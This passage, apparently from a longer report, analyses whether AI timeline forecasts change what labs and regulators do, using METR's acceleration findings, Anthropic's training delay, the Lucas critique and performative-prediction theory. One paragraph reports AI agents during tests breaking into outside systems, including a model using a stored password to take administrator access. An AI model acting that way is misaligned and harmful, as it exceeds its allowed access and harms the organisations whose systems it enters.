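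METR's report supplied most of the new evidence for the November forecasts. According to Mother Jones, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on it. They estimated that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled, but their evidence varied in quality. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae reports that METR gave these polls very little weight, because staff had put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same factor. Scripps News adds that METR's team disagreed on some points. Mother Jones also reports that OpenAI, using a similar measure on its own models, found only a small increase in the rate of progress. METR's finding is therefore good evidence about Anthropic but weaker evidence about the frontier as a whole.

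Forecasters responded within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's forecast of 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate to predict that AI able to replace human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Many others also revised their dates. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought they should have done so months earlier, since the laboratories had been saying much the same about their own pace. In this part of the sequence, the evidence clearly changed the forecasts, but how the forecasts affected the laboratories is a separate question.

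On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation including limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and announced steps that Anthropic was taking alone. The company had postponed its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable, and it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

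### Why Anthropic delayed

Anthropic disclosed a delay before either of the November publications. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a syndicated news report on the prospectus of 26 October, says that the company put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its intellectual property and its model *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. The blog Tech Trenches quotes the same passage of the prospectus, in which Anthropic wrote that it had "recently" chosen the delay. The two accounts agree on the length, the stage of training and the main reason, and all three fit what Amodei described a month later. If this was the same delay, as seems very likely, neither the forecast of 10 November nor the publication of METR's report can have caused it.

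This leaves it unclear whether the November forecasts lengthened the delay. "More than a month" and "at least six weeks" could describe the same delay, or the company could have added a week or two in between. Amodei said that Anthropic would postpone the run again if necessary, so the final length may depend on later events.

The other two steps became public only after the forecasts, so they could be responses to them. This is more plausible for the 14-day wait, because it rests on an expectation about the future. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei's argument for a legal speed limit was that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may soon be able to. However, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying on 5 November that the company would announce new safety and security steps in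 the coming weeks. At least some of the new measures were therefore in preparation five days before the AI Futures Project published anything, though it is unknown whether the 14-day wait was among them.

METR's 5 November report is a more plausible cause of Anthropic's caution than the forecast, but its publication date doesn't show when Anthropic learned of the acceleration. The data were Anthropic's own, and the company had to read METR's findings before publication in order to redact them. It had also already published estimates of the acceleration. By Mowshowitz's account, the technical document for Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 times or more about six weeks before the report, and Infobae gives 1.7 times for a later document on Haiku 5.5. The report therefore gave outsiders much more new information than it gave Anthropic. If the acceleration prompted the company's caution, it could have done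 so at any time since the summer.

Anthropic did act on a forecast of its own, rather than on a measurement. McCandlish wrote that the company had started the work with METR earlier in the year "in anticipation of progress continuing to accelerate". But Anthropic would probably have invited METR even if an outside forecaster had published a slower or faster trend, because the company knew more than the forecaster and had less reason to change its mind.

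These dates would not show a slower kind of influence. Years of published forecasts may have shaped what Anthropic's leaders consider likely, and a decision in October 2026 could reflect something they read in 2023. Amodei's account is evidence against this, because he writes that he was already working on AI's risks in 2016, before any of the forecasts discussed here. But people's memories of why they came to believe something are unreliable, and his appears in an essay that defends his company's strategy.

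The blog Tech Trenches questions whether the delay happened as described. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and nobody outside will see when pretraining begins. The blog also observes that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 kept coming close to product launches or fundraising. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic launched products and raised money so often that year that almost any warning would have come close to one or the other. The lack of verification is a stronger objection, but the run probably did move, as Tech Trenches accepts, because a false statement in a prospectus exposes a company to legal action. It might have moved for ordinary engineering reasons, with Anthropic citing security because it was the most presentable reason. For a forecaster, the delay would then be a random shock rather than a response.

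This evidence suggests that Anthropic's restraint was mainly a reaction to measured capability and to the company's own expectations, and that the published forecast had at most a small influence.

### Pauses that followed incidents

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei ruled out a security incident, or credible concern of one, as the reason for the pretraining delay. Security incidents did lead to other pauses in 2026. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. NDTV describes how four of Anthropic's models reached outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests that a partner had mistakenly left connected to the internet. In one case, an early version of a model used a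 stored password to gain administrator access to another organisation's system. In response, Anthropic suspended some of its cybersecurity evaluations and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning.

Not all of these are signs that laboratories are slowing down in response to forecasts. A company whose agents have just broken into someone else's computers will pause whether the latest forecast puts superhuman AI in 2027 or in 2047. Pauses after incidents can still be predictable. If more capable systems cause more incidents, the forecaster can estimate how often pauses will occur and how long they will last, and subtract the lost time from the drift. The result will not depend on the published forecast.

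Forecasts might still affect how long a pause lasts or how strict the conditions for ending it are. Testing this would require access to the internal discussions, or at least a comparison of similar incidents before and after a major forecast. Two or three pauses at two companies within a few months are too few for that comparison.

### Whether the frontier slowed

Most forecasts concern the best AI system in the world, not the best one at a particular company. Suppose the leading laboratory pauses for d weeks while its nearest rival, L weeks behind, keeps going. If the pause lasts longer than L weeks, the rival catches up and its progress then sets the frontier. The pause therefore delays the frontier by d or L weeks, whichever is smaller.

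In the invented example, a six-week halt by a laboratory with a three-month lead delays the frontier by the full six weeks. If the lead is only two weeks, the delay is two weeks, or about 0.12 doublings, and the one-year median falls from 128 hours to 118. A six-week halt by a laboratory in second place does not delay the frontier. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is true for Anthropic's own position, but having competitors so close also limits how much its halt can delay the frontier.

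Rivals gave no clear sign of slowing. Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, from late November, lists new releases from OpenAI (Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2) and Google (Gemini Neon). *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, reports that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, told investors on 28 October that AI was already speeding up Google's training and releases and that he expected more of this over the next year. But these releases are weak evidence of how companies reacted to the autumn's essays and forecasts, because companies plan and train models months before releasing them. A change of course in September or November would appear in the models of 2027. Anthropic itself released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for a slower pace.

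Statements of support don't show that a lab has changed its plans. The Indian Express names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as supporters of Amodei's September call, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump as opponents. The three supporters could agree without postponing anything. Better evidence would be the starting dates of their next large training runs, the share of compute they give to research, or a waiting period like Anthropic's with an outside evaluator to check it.

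Amodei expects rivals to copy restraint. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", a company adopts a safety practice, job candidates cite it as a reason for joining, and competitors then adopt it to avoid losing staff. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. This may work for practices that require little sacrifice. But a company that slows its training schedule loses its position in the market, and recruits may prefer the laboratory with the best models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic's effort to stay in front also pushes others to race towards more powerful AI.

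Anthropic's prospectus supports his reading. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes from it that the company would accept embedded outside evaluators on its own, but would slow its pace further only if the whole industry did. He also concludes that its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if this fails. The six-week delay, disclosed in the same document, is some evidence against the first conclusion, but it was limited and its stated purpose was security. The staff move was also limited. It involved more than 100 people, about 2% of a workforce of roughly 5,300, although the group includes some senior technical leaders.

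### Moore's law and investment

Moore's law is the standard example of a forecast that speeds up what it predicts. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for another ten years. In 1975 he revised the doubling period to two years. By the 1990s the American chip industry was publishing roadmaps that used the trend to set dates for each generation of chips and listed the technical problems to solve by then. An international version followed and ran until 2016. Moore came to describe his law as more or less self-fulfilling, because every company believed it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace with it.

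The roadmaps worked partly by coordinating suppliers. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, new materials and new design software, and a supplier of any one of these loses money if it is ready years before the others. A shared timetable reduces that risk. In the late 1990s chipmakers beat the published dates, and the roadmap's editors brought later dates forward. So a forecast can lead to faster progress than it predicts if each reader treats it as the minimum that competitors will achieve.

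Nobody knows how much of the growth came from the roadmap, because smaller transistors were cheaper and faster, and chipmakers had strong reasons to shrink them even without a common timetable. Growth later slowed despite the incentives to keep to the curve. In the 2010s, manufacturing became so difficult and expensive that the leading firms missed their dates.

AI has no equivalent roadmap. METR plots time horizons but assigns no tasks to suppliers, and labs keep their methods secret from one another. Anthropic let METR publish the speed of its progress but redacted the causes, apparently because it expected rivals to gain more from knowing how it had accelerated than from knowing by how much.

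The closer parallel is spending on computing power, which companies must commit to years before they use it. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November listed $895.4 billion in contractual obligations. That is about 26 times the company's revenue over the 12 months to September, which was about $35 billion. Many of the contracts run for years, but no company would commit to such sums unless it expected to grow very fast.

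Published forecasts may not have created that expectation. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, against $1.2 billion a year earlier, and an investor who had never seen METR's plot could extrapolate from that growth and reach the same decision. To isolate the effect of capability forecasts, a researcher could compare companies with similar revenue growth but different exposure to the forecasts, or look for investment documents that use a capability forecast to justify a specific purchase. A forecast quoted in a pitch to investors would be weaker evidence, because it would show that the seller found the forecast persuasive but not that the buyer did.

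Share prices react faster than construction plans but are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of Amodei's second essay. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding the company to its global indexes at the end of that day, and index funds had to buy the shares whatever Amodei had written. The rise is therefore weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay. Tech Trenches, which reports both the rise and the index change, rightly does not say how much of the rise the essay caused.

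In the forecaster's table, investors and chip suppliers probably have a positive sign. The size of their effect is unknown, and the delay is so long that it would barely change a one-year forecast, but a forecast published today could alter how much compute exists in three or four years.

### Governments

Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027*. Asked whether the American government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, he said he did not know, because China might not pause. The stated aim of *AI 2027* was to start a wide conversation about how to steer towards good outcomes. Vance took the risk seriously but still thought in terms of a race. The interview does not show that any policy changed, but it is a reason not to assume that an alarmed government will slow AI down.

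To establish that a forecast influenced policy, a researcher would look for a law, budget or order whose drafters used the forecast to choose a date or a number, and then ask whether a different forecast would have changed their choice. A citation in a speech is weaker evidence, since politicians often find sources for positions they already hold.

In *Powerless Predictions*, written a month after *AI 2027* appeared in 2025, Leicht argues that even the most prominent AI predictions have barely influenced policy work. He says there are skilled forecasters and active policy organisations, but almost nobody works out what a forecast implies for political strategy. He points to the campaigns for AI safety in 2023 and 2024. Their organisers did not anticipate that AI's growing economic value would change politicians' incentives, or that close ties to one party would leave their achievements vulnerable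 when the other took power. The results included the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI and the veto of SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that relied on a threshold of training compute. Leicht thinks forecasts available at the time could have warned the organisers.

This is a serious challenge to the assumption that influential forecasts produce policy. If the people closest to the forecasters did not use the forecasts, legislators with less time and interest probably did not either. But the argument is narrower than the title suggests. Leicht examines advocates, not laboratories or investors, and he judges influence mostly by whether advocates won. A forecast could have changed officials' behaviour in ways the forecasters disliked, for example by persuading officials to support a faster national programme. Leicht himself mentions the suspicion that predictions of rapid progress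 help to bring it about.

His explanation of when policy does change is more useful to a forecaster. He thinks AI policy moves in short windows that open after a shock, such as the first major misuse of AI or the first visible wave of job losses. Outside those windows, economic and geopolitical pressure defeats most proposals. If he is right, a forecast affects law mainly by influencing which proposals people have ready when a window opens. The delay in the table then depends on when the next shock comes, and a study that looked for new laws in the months after each big forecast would miss the effect.

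Events in late 2026 may have created an opportunity to see how labs and regulators respond to forecasts. Lotz reports growing calls in Washington for new restrictions on AI, with the balance of power there about to shift. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, predicted very rapid progress and called for a pause after METR's report. Mother Jones notes that he spoke in a personal capacity, but unlike most people who make such forecasts, he has a vote on a lab's board. If OpenAI's board considered a pause, its minutes would be among the best evidence on whether forecasts change what labs do.

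Developers can also respond to existing rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, which brings extra duties. A developer might plan a run just below that threshold to avoid them. Economists detect this kind of behaviour by looking for *bunching*, an unusual number of cases just under a threshold and a gap just above it. Using this method on AI requires accurate figures for training compute, which laboratories seldom publish. An outside estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two or three cannot distinguish a run at 90% of the threshold from one at 110%. Even clear bunching would be a response to the law, and would involve a forecast only if lawmakers had used one to choose the threshold or if developers had changed their plans because they expected a new threshold.

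### Slowing that needs no forecast

AI progress can slow after an alarming forecast even if nobody reacted to the forecast. In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, Leicht argues that very fast progress creates obstacles to further progress in three ways. Developers that grow quickly must build large organisations for sales, support and legal work, which can damage the research culture that produced their success. Customers' use of AI competes with research for a limited supply of chips. People who see machines take over their work or pastimes will demand that politicians intervene.

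The competition for chips is the easiest of these to quantify. In Leicht's example, over one year an AI agent becomes able to work for twice as long and people use it twice as much, so it needs four times the compute. If the cost of running a given model falls threefold over that year, total demand for compute still rises by a third. New factories and power plants take years to build, so the supply of chips in a given year depends largely on decisions made well before then. Faster progress would therefore leave a smaller share of chips for research.

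All three frictions depend on how fast AI actually improves and spreads, so they would operate the same way if nobody had published a forecast. A forecaster who attributed the slowdown to readers would therefore mistakenly adjust the forecast for its influence, instead of making the drift decline as progress speeds up. Only the backlash may partly depend on forecasts, because people may also fear changes they have read about but not yet experienced.

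The data give Leicht's argument mixed support. If resistance built up quickly enough to matter from one year to the next, slow years should tend to follow fast ones. Farmer and Lafond's data on earlier technologies showed the opposite pattern, though none of those technologies spread nearly as fast as AI. Leicht also doubted that AI-assisted research would let developers get around the constraint on compute. METR's finding that Anthropic sped up without faster growth in compute is evidence against this view, while OpenAI's much smaller speed-up fits it better. Neither company's figures show how much faster it would have progressed without the frictions Leicht describes, and the compute limits and political reactions he expects may take longer than a year to appear.

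## Testing whether the response makes the forecast wrong

Labs and regulators can react to a trend forecast without making it wrong. If they were already reacting to forecasts during the years used to fit the drift, the drift includes the effect of their reactions, and a forecaster who adjusts for that effect again counts it twice.

### When the trend already contains the response

In the invented example, the trend takes the horizon from 16 hours to 128 in a year, or from 4 to 7 on the base-2 log scale. Suppose recipients had planned for only 64 hours, or 6. For each doubling by which a published forecast exceeds their plans, they hold back enough to cut growth by half a doubling. The *response coefficient* k, the change in the average outcome when the published forecast rises by one unit, is then −0.5.

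Now suppose that recipients have always behaved this way, and that forecasts have always exceeded their plans by one doubling. Growth would have averaged 3.5 doublings a year without the response, which removed half a doubling each year. The drift of 3 that the forecaster measured therefore already includes the response. Publishing 7 produces the same restraint as before, and the average outcome is 7. If the forecaster lowered the forecast to 6.67 to allow for the response, the average outcome would be 7.17, half a doubling above the forecast.

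This is the best defence of plain trends, and it doesn't require the forecaster to know who responds or why. But it holds only if recipients keep responding as strongly and forecasts keep exceeding their plans by the same amount. If k changed to −1.5, publishing a forecast of 7 would lead to an average outcome of 6. If k stayed the same but recipients had come to plan for 7, they would have no reason to hold back, and the average outcome would be 7.5.

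The general argument against relying on such constancy is now known as the *Lucas critique*, after the economist Robert Lucas, who made it in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). He was writing about the large statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. The equations in these models summarise how people spend, invest and set prices, which depends partly on what they expect the government to do. When the government adopts a new policy rule, people's behaviour changes, and estimates from the old period stop applying.

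One of his examples is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. In his model, firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because they mistake part of the general rise for stronger demand for their own product. If inflation usually runs at 2%, a year of 5% brings extra output, and a statistician finds a stable relationship between the two. If the government then holds inflation at 5%, firms come to expect 5% and the extra output disappears. The statistician could not have predicted this from the old data alone, because average inflation had never changed in that period.

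Lucas considered his conclusion "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting. Forecasters who regularly refit their models can follow slow changes in behaviour. Suppose a new rule permanently lowers AI growth by half a doubling a year, and a forecaster always averages the latest three years. The forecast is too high by 0.5 doublings in the first year, 0.33 in the second and 0.17 in the third, and after that the average has caught up. Lucas also thought that a random walk probably described shifts due to technological change well. That supports using one for AI progress that comes from discoveries, but it gives less support for using one for progress that depends on budgets and the timing of training runs.

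He argued that behaviour can change quickly. For example, when a government announces a temporary income-tax surcharge, people barely cut their spending, so the share of after-tax income they spend jumps immediately.

### Signs that the rule has changed

Dates provide the simplest evidence. METR introduced the time horizon in 2025 and calculated it back to 2019, so for most of those years nobody could have responded to a forecast of it. Recipients may have responded to older forecasts based on compute, but the fitted drift can contain little response to METR's trend. Similarly, Anthropic announced its commitment to a 14-day wait in November 2026, so earlier data can't show its effect.

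Forecasters' own habits are weaker evidence. Lucas noticed that economic forecasters rarely used data from before 1947, although annual figures went back to 1929. They also re-estimated their equations often and adjusted their forecasts when recent errors were all in the same direction. If the underlying relationships had been fixed, the older data would have made the estimates more precise. Some AI forecasters similarly prefer METR's data since 2024 to the full series, which suggests that the drift has changed, but better methods or faster growth in compute could have changed it without any response to forecasts.

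A more direct test compares forecast errors with how much each forecast surprised its recipients. In the example, the outcome differs from the trend by k times the gap between the forecast and recipients' plans, plus a random shock. If a forecaster has a record of those plans, such as budgets and hiring targets, they can plot the errors against the gaps and estimate k from the slope. This works only if the gap varies from year to year. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) studies how to detect this kind of influence in data streams, where new cases keep arriving, whereas a yearly forecast of the AI frontier adds only one point a year to the plot.

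The slope also mixes the response to the forecast with the response to the evidence behind it. A forecaster who only wants to predict the outcome can use the mixed slope as long as evidence and forecasts keep moving together. To decide which number to publish, the forecaster needs the effect of the published number alone. In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Grossman distinguishes forecasts from counterfactuals and argues that economists can forecast better by modelling policy as something governments choose for reasons.

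Lucas thought responses were predictable only when people understood the rule they were responding to. If a government announces and explains a rule, past experience with similar rules may help outsiders estimate the response, but if it changes course through unexplained decisions, people work out the new policy gradually and no outsider can estimate how their behaviour will shift. For the same reason, a forecaster can model a laboratory's standing commitment to wait 14 days more easily than a one-off postponement.

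### How far the response moves the outcome

From here on, the response in the example is new. Recipients ignored forecasts in the years behind the fitted drift, and now they read them. If the forecaster publishes F,

average outcome = 7 + k(F − 6)

If the published forecast is 6, it matches what recipients already expected, so the trend continues to 7. Publishing any other number changes the outcome by k for each doubling of surprise.

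With k = −0.5, publishing 7 leads to an average outcome of 6.5, or 91 hours. The 80% interval of 53 to 311 hours then contains only about 75% of outcomes. This drop in coverage is slightly smaller than the drop from ignoring the uncertainty in a drift estimated from three years of data. The outcome falls below the interval 22% of the time and above it 4% of the time, whereas an 80% interval should miss 10% of the time on each side.

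The forecaster could restore 80% coverage by widening the interval to between 47 and 347 hours, but most of the misses would still be on the low side. Moving the forecast works better. If publishing F also brings an average outcome of F, then F = 7 + k(F − 6), which gives

F = (7 − 6k)/(1 − k)

For k = −0.5, the self-consistent forecast is 6.67, or 102 hours. Its 80% interval runs from 42 to 247 hours, with a 10% chance that the outcome falls below that range and a 10% chance that it falls above.

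A positive k has the opposite effect. With k = +0.5, publishing a forecast of 7 leads to an average outcome of 7.5, and the self-consistent forecast is 8, or 256 hours. That is double the baseline, and the extra doubling happens only because the forecaster predicted it.

With k = −1.5, publishing 7 lowers the average outcome to 5.5, or 45 hours, and coverage to about 41%. A forecaster who knows the trend and the size of the shocks would need only four yearly forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting a response this strong at the usual 5% significance level, compared with about 32 for k = −0.5. Smaller responses may not be worth correcting for. For example, if publishing 7 instead of 6 halted all frontier development for six weeks, k would be about −0.35 and coverage would be 77%.

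Correcting for the wrong k can make a forecast less accurate. Suppose the forecaster assumes k = −0.5 and publishes 6.67. If recipients ignore forecasts, the average outcome is 7, so the corrected forecast misses by a third of a doubling, while the baseline of 7 would have been right. If the true k is −0.2, both forecasts miss by 0.2, so the correction helps only if k is more negative than that. If k is +0.5, the correction increases the miss from 0.5 to 0.67. A forecaster who is unsure of the sign of k should usually publish the baseline uncorrected.

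### Revising the forecast repeatedly

A forecaster who doesn't know k might publish 7, observe how recipients change their plans, publish the new expected outcome, and repeat the process. Suppose recipients react only to the latest number. With k = −0.5, the forecasts run 7, 6.5, 6.75, 6.63 and settle at 6.67. With k = +0.5, they rise from 7 to 7.5 and 7.75 and settle at 8.

With k = −1.5, a self-consistent forecast exists at 6.4, but the forecaster never reaches it. The revisions run 7, 5.5, 7.75, 4.4, 9.4, each further from 6.4 than the last. An alarming forecast causes so much restraint that the next forecast is too low, and the low forecast reassures recipients so much that progress exceeds it.

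To see when revision works, let F* be the self-consistent forecast and F′ the revision that follows F. Then F′ = 7 + k(F − 6) and F* = 7 + k(F* − 6). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

F′ − F* = k(F − F*)

Each revision multiplies the distance from F* by k, so the forecasts converge only if k is between −1 and 1. At k = −1, they alternate between 7 and 6 forever. At k = +1, the outcome is always one doubling higher than the forecast, so no self-consistent forecast exists. At k = +1.5, the only self-consistent forecast is 4, which means no progress, and a forecaster who starts at 7 moves away from it, to 8.5 and then 10.75.

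*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this result for machine learning models that developers retrain on data their predictions have influenced. It defines *sensitivity*, ε, as the most that the distribution of outcomes can move per unit of change in the model's parameters. Retraining converges to a single point if ε is smaller than γ/β and can fail to converge otherwise. Here γ describes how sharply the error measure curves, and β describes how fast its slope can change. For squared error on one number, γ and β are equal, so the condition for convergence is that k lies between −1 and 1.

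Even inside that range, convergence can be too slow to help. Four revisions remove 94% of the initial distance when k = −0.5, but removing 90% takes 22 revisions when k = −0.9, or about 22 years for an annual forecast. The theorem also assumes that the same forecast always produces the same distribution of outcomes, which is unlikely to be true of AI companies. A laboratory that cancels a data-centre contract after an alarming forecast may be unable to get it back when the forecaster publishes a lower number, and recipients who have read a forecast of 7 may no longer plan for 6.

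Forecasters can reduce the swings by giving some weight to earlier results. In the example with k = −1.5, a forecaster who moves only halfway from the last forecast to each new expected outcome would publish 7, 6.25, 6.44 and 6.39, and settle at 6.4. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) reports better convergence, in theory and in experiments, when retraining also uses data from earlier rounds.

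### When no single forecast is correct

So far recipients have responded in proportion to the forecast, but a regulator may act only when the forecast passes a threshold. Suppose the only response is that a regulator pauses development whenever F exceeds 6.5, or 91 hours, and the pause reduces the average outcome from 7 to 5.5. A forecast of 6.5 or less triggers no pause, so the average outcome is 7, which is above the forecast. Any higher forecast triggers the pause and is too high, because the average outcome falls to 5.5. No forecast therefore matches the average outcome that follows it, and a forecaster who keeps revising to match that outcome alternates between 7 and 5.5.

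*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above one half. Distancing prevents the infections, which otherwise occur. No single probability can be correct, because any forecast above one half leads to few infections and any other forecast leads to many. The forecaster can still correctly say that infections will be few with distancing and many without it.

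The problem changes if the regulator is less predictable. Suppose the chance of a pause rises steadily from 0 at F = 5.5 to 1 at F = 7. The chance is (F − 5.5)/1.5, and a pause costs 1.5 doublings, so

average outcome = 7 − 1.5 × (F − 5.5)/1.5 = 12.5 − F

This equals F when F = 6.25 (76 hours), where the chance of a pause is 50%. The forecaster couldn't find this answer by full revision, because the slope is −1, so forecasts starting from 7 alternate between 7 and 5.5.

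To make the forecast self-consistent, the forecaster has to widen the interval as well as get the average right. Outcomes centre on 7 half the time and on 5.5 the other half, so they vary more than the yearly shock alone implies. An interval of the usual width, centred on 6.25, would contain only 68% of them. For 80% coverage, the interval has to run from about 25 to 235 hours.

The chance of a pause could rise gradually with the forecast even if the regulator has a fixed threshold. If the forecaster knows only that the threshold lies between 5.5 and 7, and considers every value equally likely, the calculation is the same. Publishing 6.25 with a 50% chance of a pause is a reasonable statement of what the forecaster knows. But a pause at 6.25 shows that the threshold is lower, and after a few such forecasts the forecaster may know it well enough for the original problem to return. This complicates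 Lucas's preference for announced rules, because an announced threshold makes the regulator's behaviour easier to predict but can leave the forecaster with no correct number to publish.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that forecasters can handle sudden responses by randomising. In the example, the forecaster could publish a number just below 6.5 two-thirds of the time and just above it one-third of the time. The average outcome would be two-thirds of 7 plus one-third of 5.5, or 6.5, which matches the average forecast. The method suits a hospital or website that makes thousands of predictions. It would be a poor way to publish one prominent forecast a year, because a random draw would decide whether the regulator stopped the industry, and either number would still be wrong on average.

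### The continuity argument

When the chance of a pause rises steadily with the forecast F, a correct forecast exists because the average outcome has no jump. The average outcome is 1.5 above the forecast at F = 5.5 and 1.5 below it at F = 7. Between these values the difference changes gradually, so it must be zero somewhere. With the fixed threshold, the difference jumps from +0.5 to −1 at F = 6.5 without passing through zero.

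The proofs from 1954 share a core argument. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* applied it to price forecasts, while Simon applied it to election forecasts that might lead voters to join the likely winner or support the underdog. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the argument with a square. The horizontal axis shows the forecast, the vertical axis shows the resulting outcome, and the two are equal along the diagonal. Any line drawn from the left side of the square to the right without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal.

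The sides of the square matter as well as the unbroken line, because they keep the outcome within limits. When k = +1, the response is smooth, but the outcome is always one doubling ahead of the forecast, so no forecast is self-consistent. If limited chip supply capped the horizon at 9, or 512 hours, a forecast of 9 would be self-consistent, and it would describe a race that had used up all the available chips.

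These proofs answered Morgenstern's claim that a valid published forecast was impossible, but they don't show which number to publish. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that a forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model needs to know the whole response, including how much people will believe the forecast. In the example, if doubts about the forecast halved the recipients' response, k would be −0.25 and the self-consistent forecast would be 6.8 instead of 6.67. Forecasters therefore have to account for their own reputation when calculating the forecast.

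Later researchers disagreed about how often a correct forecast exists. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintained that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct alternative. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled markets under uncertainty and found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data. For AI, the risk of having no correct forecast is greatest when one regulator or laboratory responds at a sharp threshold and has enough power to move the whole frontier. The risk is lower when many companies respond at different thresholds, because their combined effect is closer to a smooth curve.

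A sudden response in the same direction as the forecast can instead make two different forecasts correct. Suppose laboratories start racing if F exceeds 7.5, and the race raises the average outcome from 7 to 8. Forecasts of 7 and 8 are then both correct, because only the forecast of 8 starts the race. Palacio-Vera finds that when people do what they expect others to do (he calls them "trackers"), a published prediction they fully believe can come true even if no correct private prediction exists. The forecaster can't use accuracy to choose between 7 and 8, but that choice determines whether the laboratories race.

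### Stability and optimality

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two standards for a forecast that influences its outcome. A forecast is *performatively stable* if, on the outcomes that follow its publication, no other forecast would have had a smaller expected error. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the smallest expected error when every forecast is judged on the outcomes that its own publication would cause. A forecaster can check for stability by comparing alternatives on data already collected, but checking for optimality requires knowing what would have happened after forecasts that nobody published.

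In the examples with k = −0.5 and k = +0.5, the same forecast meets both standards, because the self-consistent forecast has no average error and the random shocks are equally large whatever the forecaster publishes. Different forecasts can meet the two standards when the forecast also changes how predictable the outcome is.

Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose heads has a 60% chance if the forecaster publishes 50%, and this chance rises by 0.2 percentage points for each point added to the forecast. The stable forecast is 62.5%, because publishing it makes the chance of heads 62.5%. The optimal forecast, which minimizes expected squared error, is 66.7%, although the chance of heads is then only 63.3%. This higher forecast is slightly dishonest, but it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which reduces the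 expected squared error from 0.2344 to 0.2333.

With a stronger response, a stable forecast can be the worst one available. Suppose that publishing a probability p for some event makes its true probability 0.5 + 0.8(p − 0.5). A forecaster who starts at 90% finds that the event happens 82% of the time, revises to 82%, then to about 76%, and eventually approaches 50%. The forecast is stable at 50%, but its expected squared error is 0.25, up from 0.154 at the start and the largest of any forecast in this example. The stable forecast is also the worst whenever the coefficient, here 0.8, is between 0.5 and 1. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) identifies the same range for squared error in its own example, where methods that search for stable points end at the largest possible error.

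Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable forecasts to echo chambers, because the data that follow never give a reason to change them. Perdomo proved in 2025 that a forecast can pass every test of calibration, meaning that events happen as often as predicted, and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. A good record therefore doesn't rule out that the forecaster influenced the outcome, or show that another forecast would have done worse.

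Choosing the optimal forecast has its own danger, which is clearest with the regulator who pauses development above 6.5. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy will publish a number just low enough to keep that regulator from acting. No stable forecast exists in this case, but 6.5 is optimal. Publishing it avoids the pause, and the average outcome is then 7, so the forecast misses by only half a doubling. Publishing 7 would trigger the pause and miss by 1.5 doublings.

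Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide such gains into *learning*, which is fitting the current situation better, and *steering*, which is moving the world to a situation that is easier to predict. Suppose the forecaster has been publishing 7 and seeing average outcomes of 5.5, for a squared miss of 2.25. Moving to 6.5 would reduce it to 1 if outcomes stayed at 5.5, and this part of the gain is learning. But the regulator then lifts the pause, so outcomes rise to 7 and the squared miss falls to 0.25. This additional gain is steering, and here it defeats the purpose of the regulator's rule.

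Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for suitably well-behaved measures of error, the distance between any stable forecast and any optimal one is at most proportional to the sensitivity. So when the response is weak (k is close to zero), the forecaster can look for a self-consistent forecast with little risk that a very different one would have scored better.

### Delay

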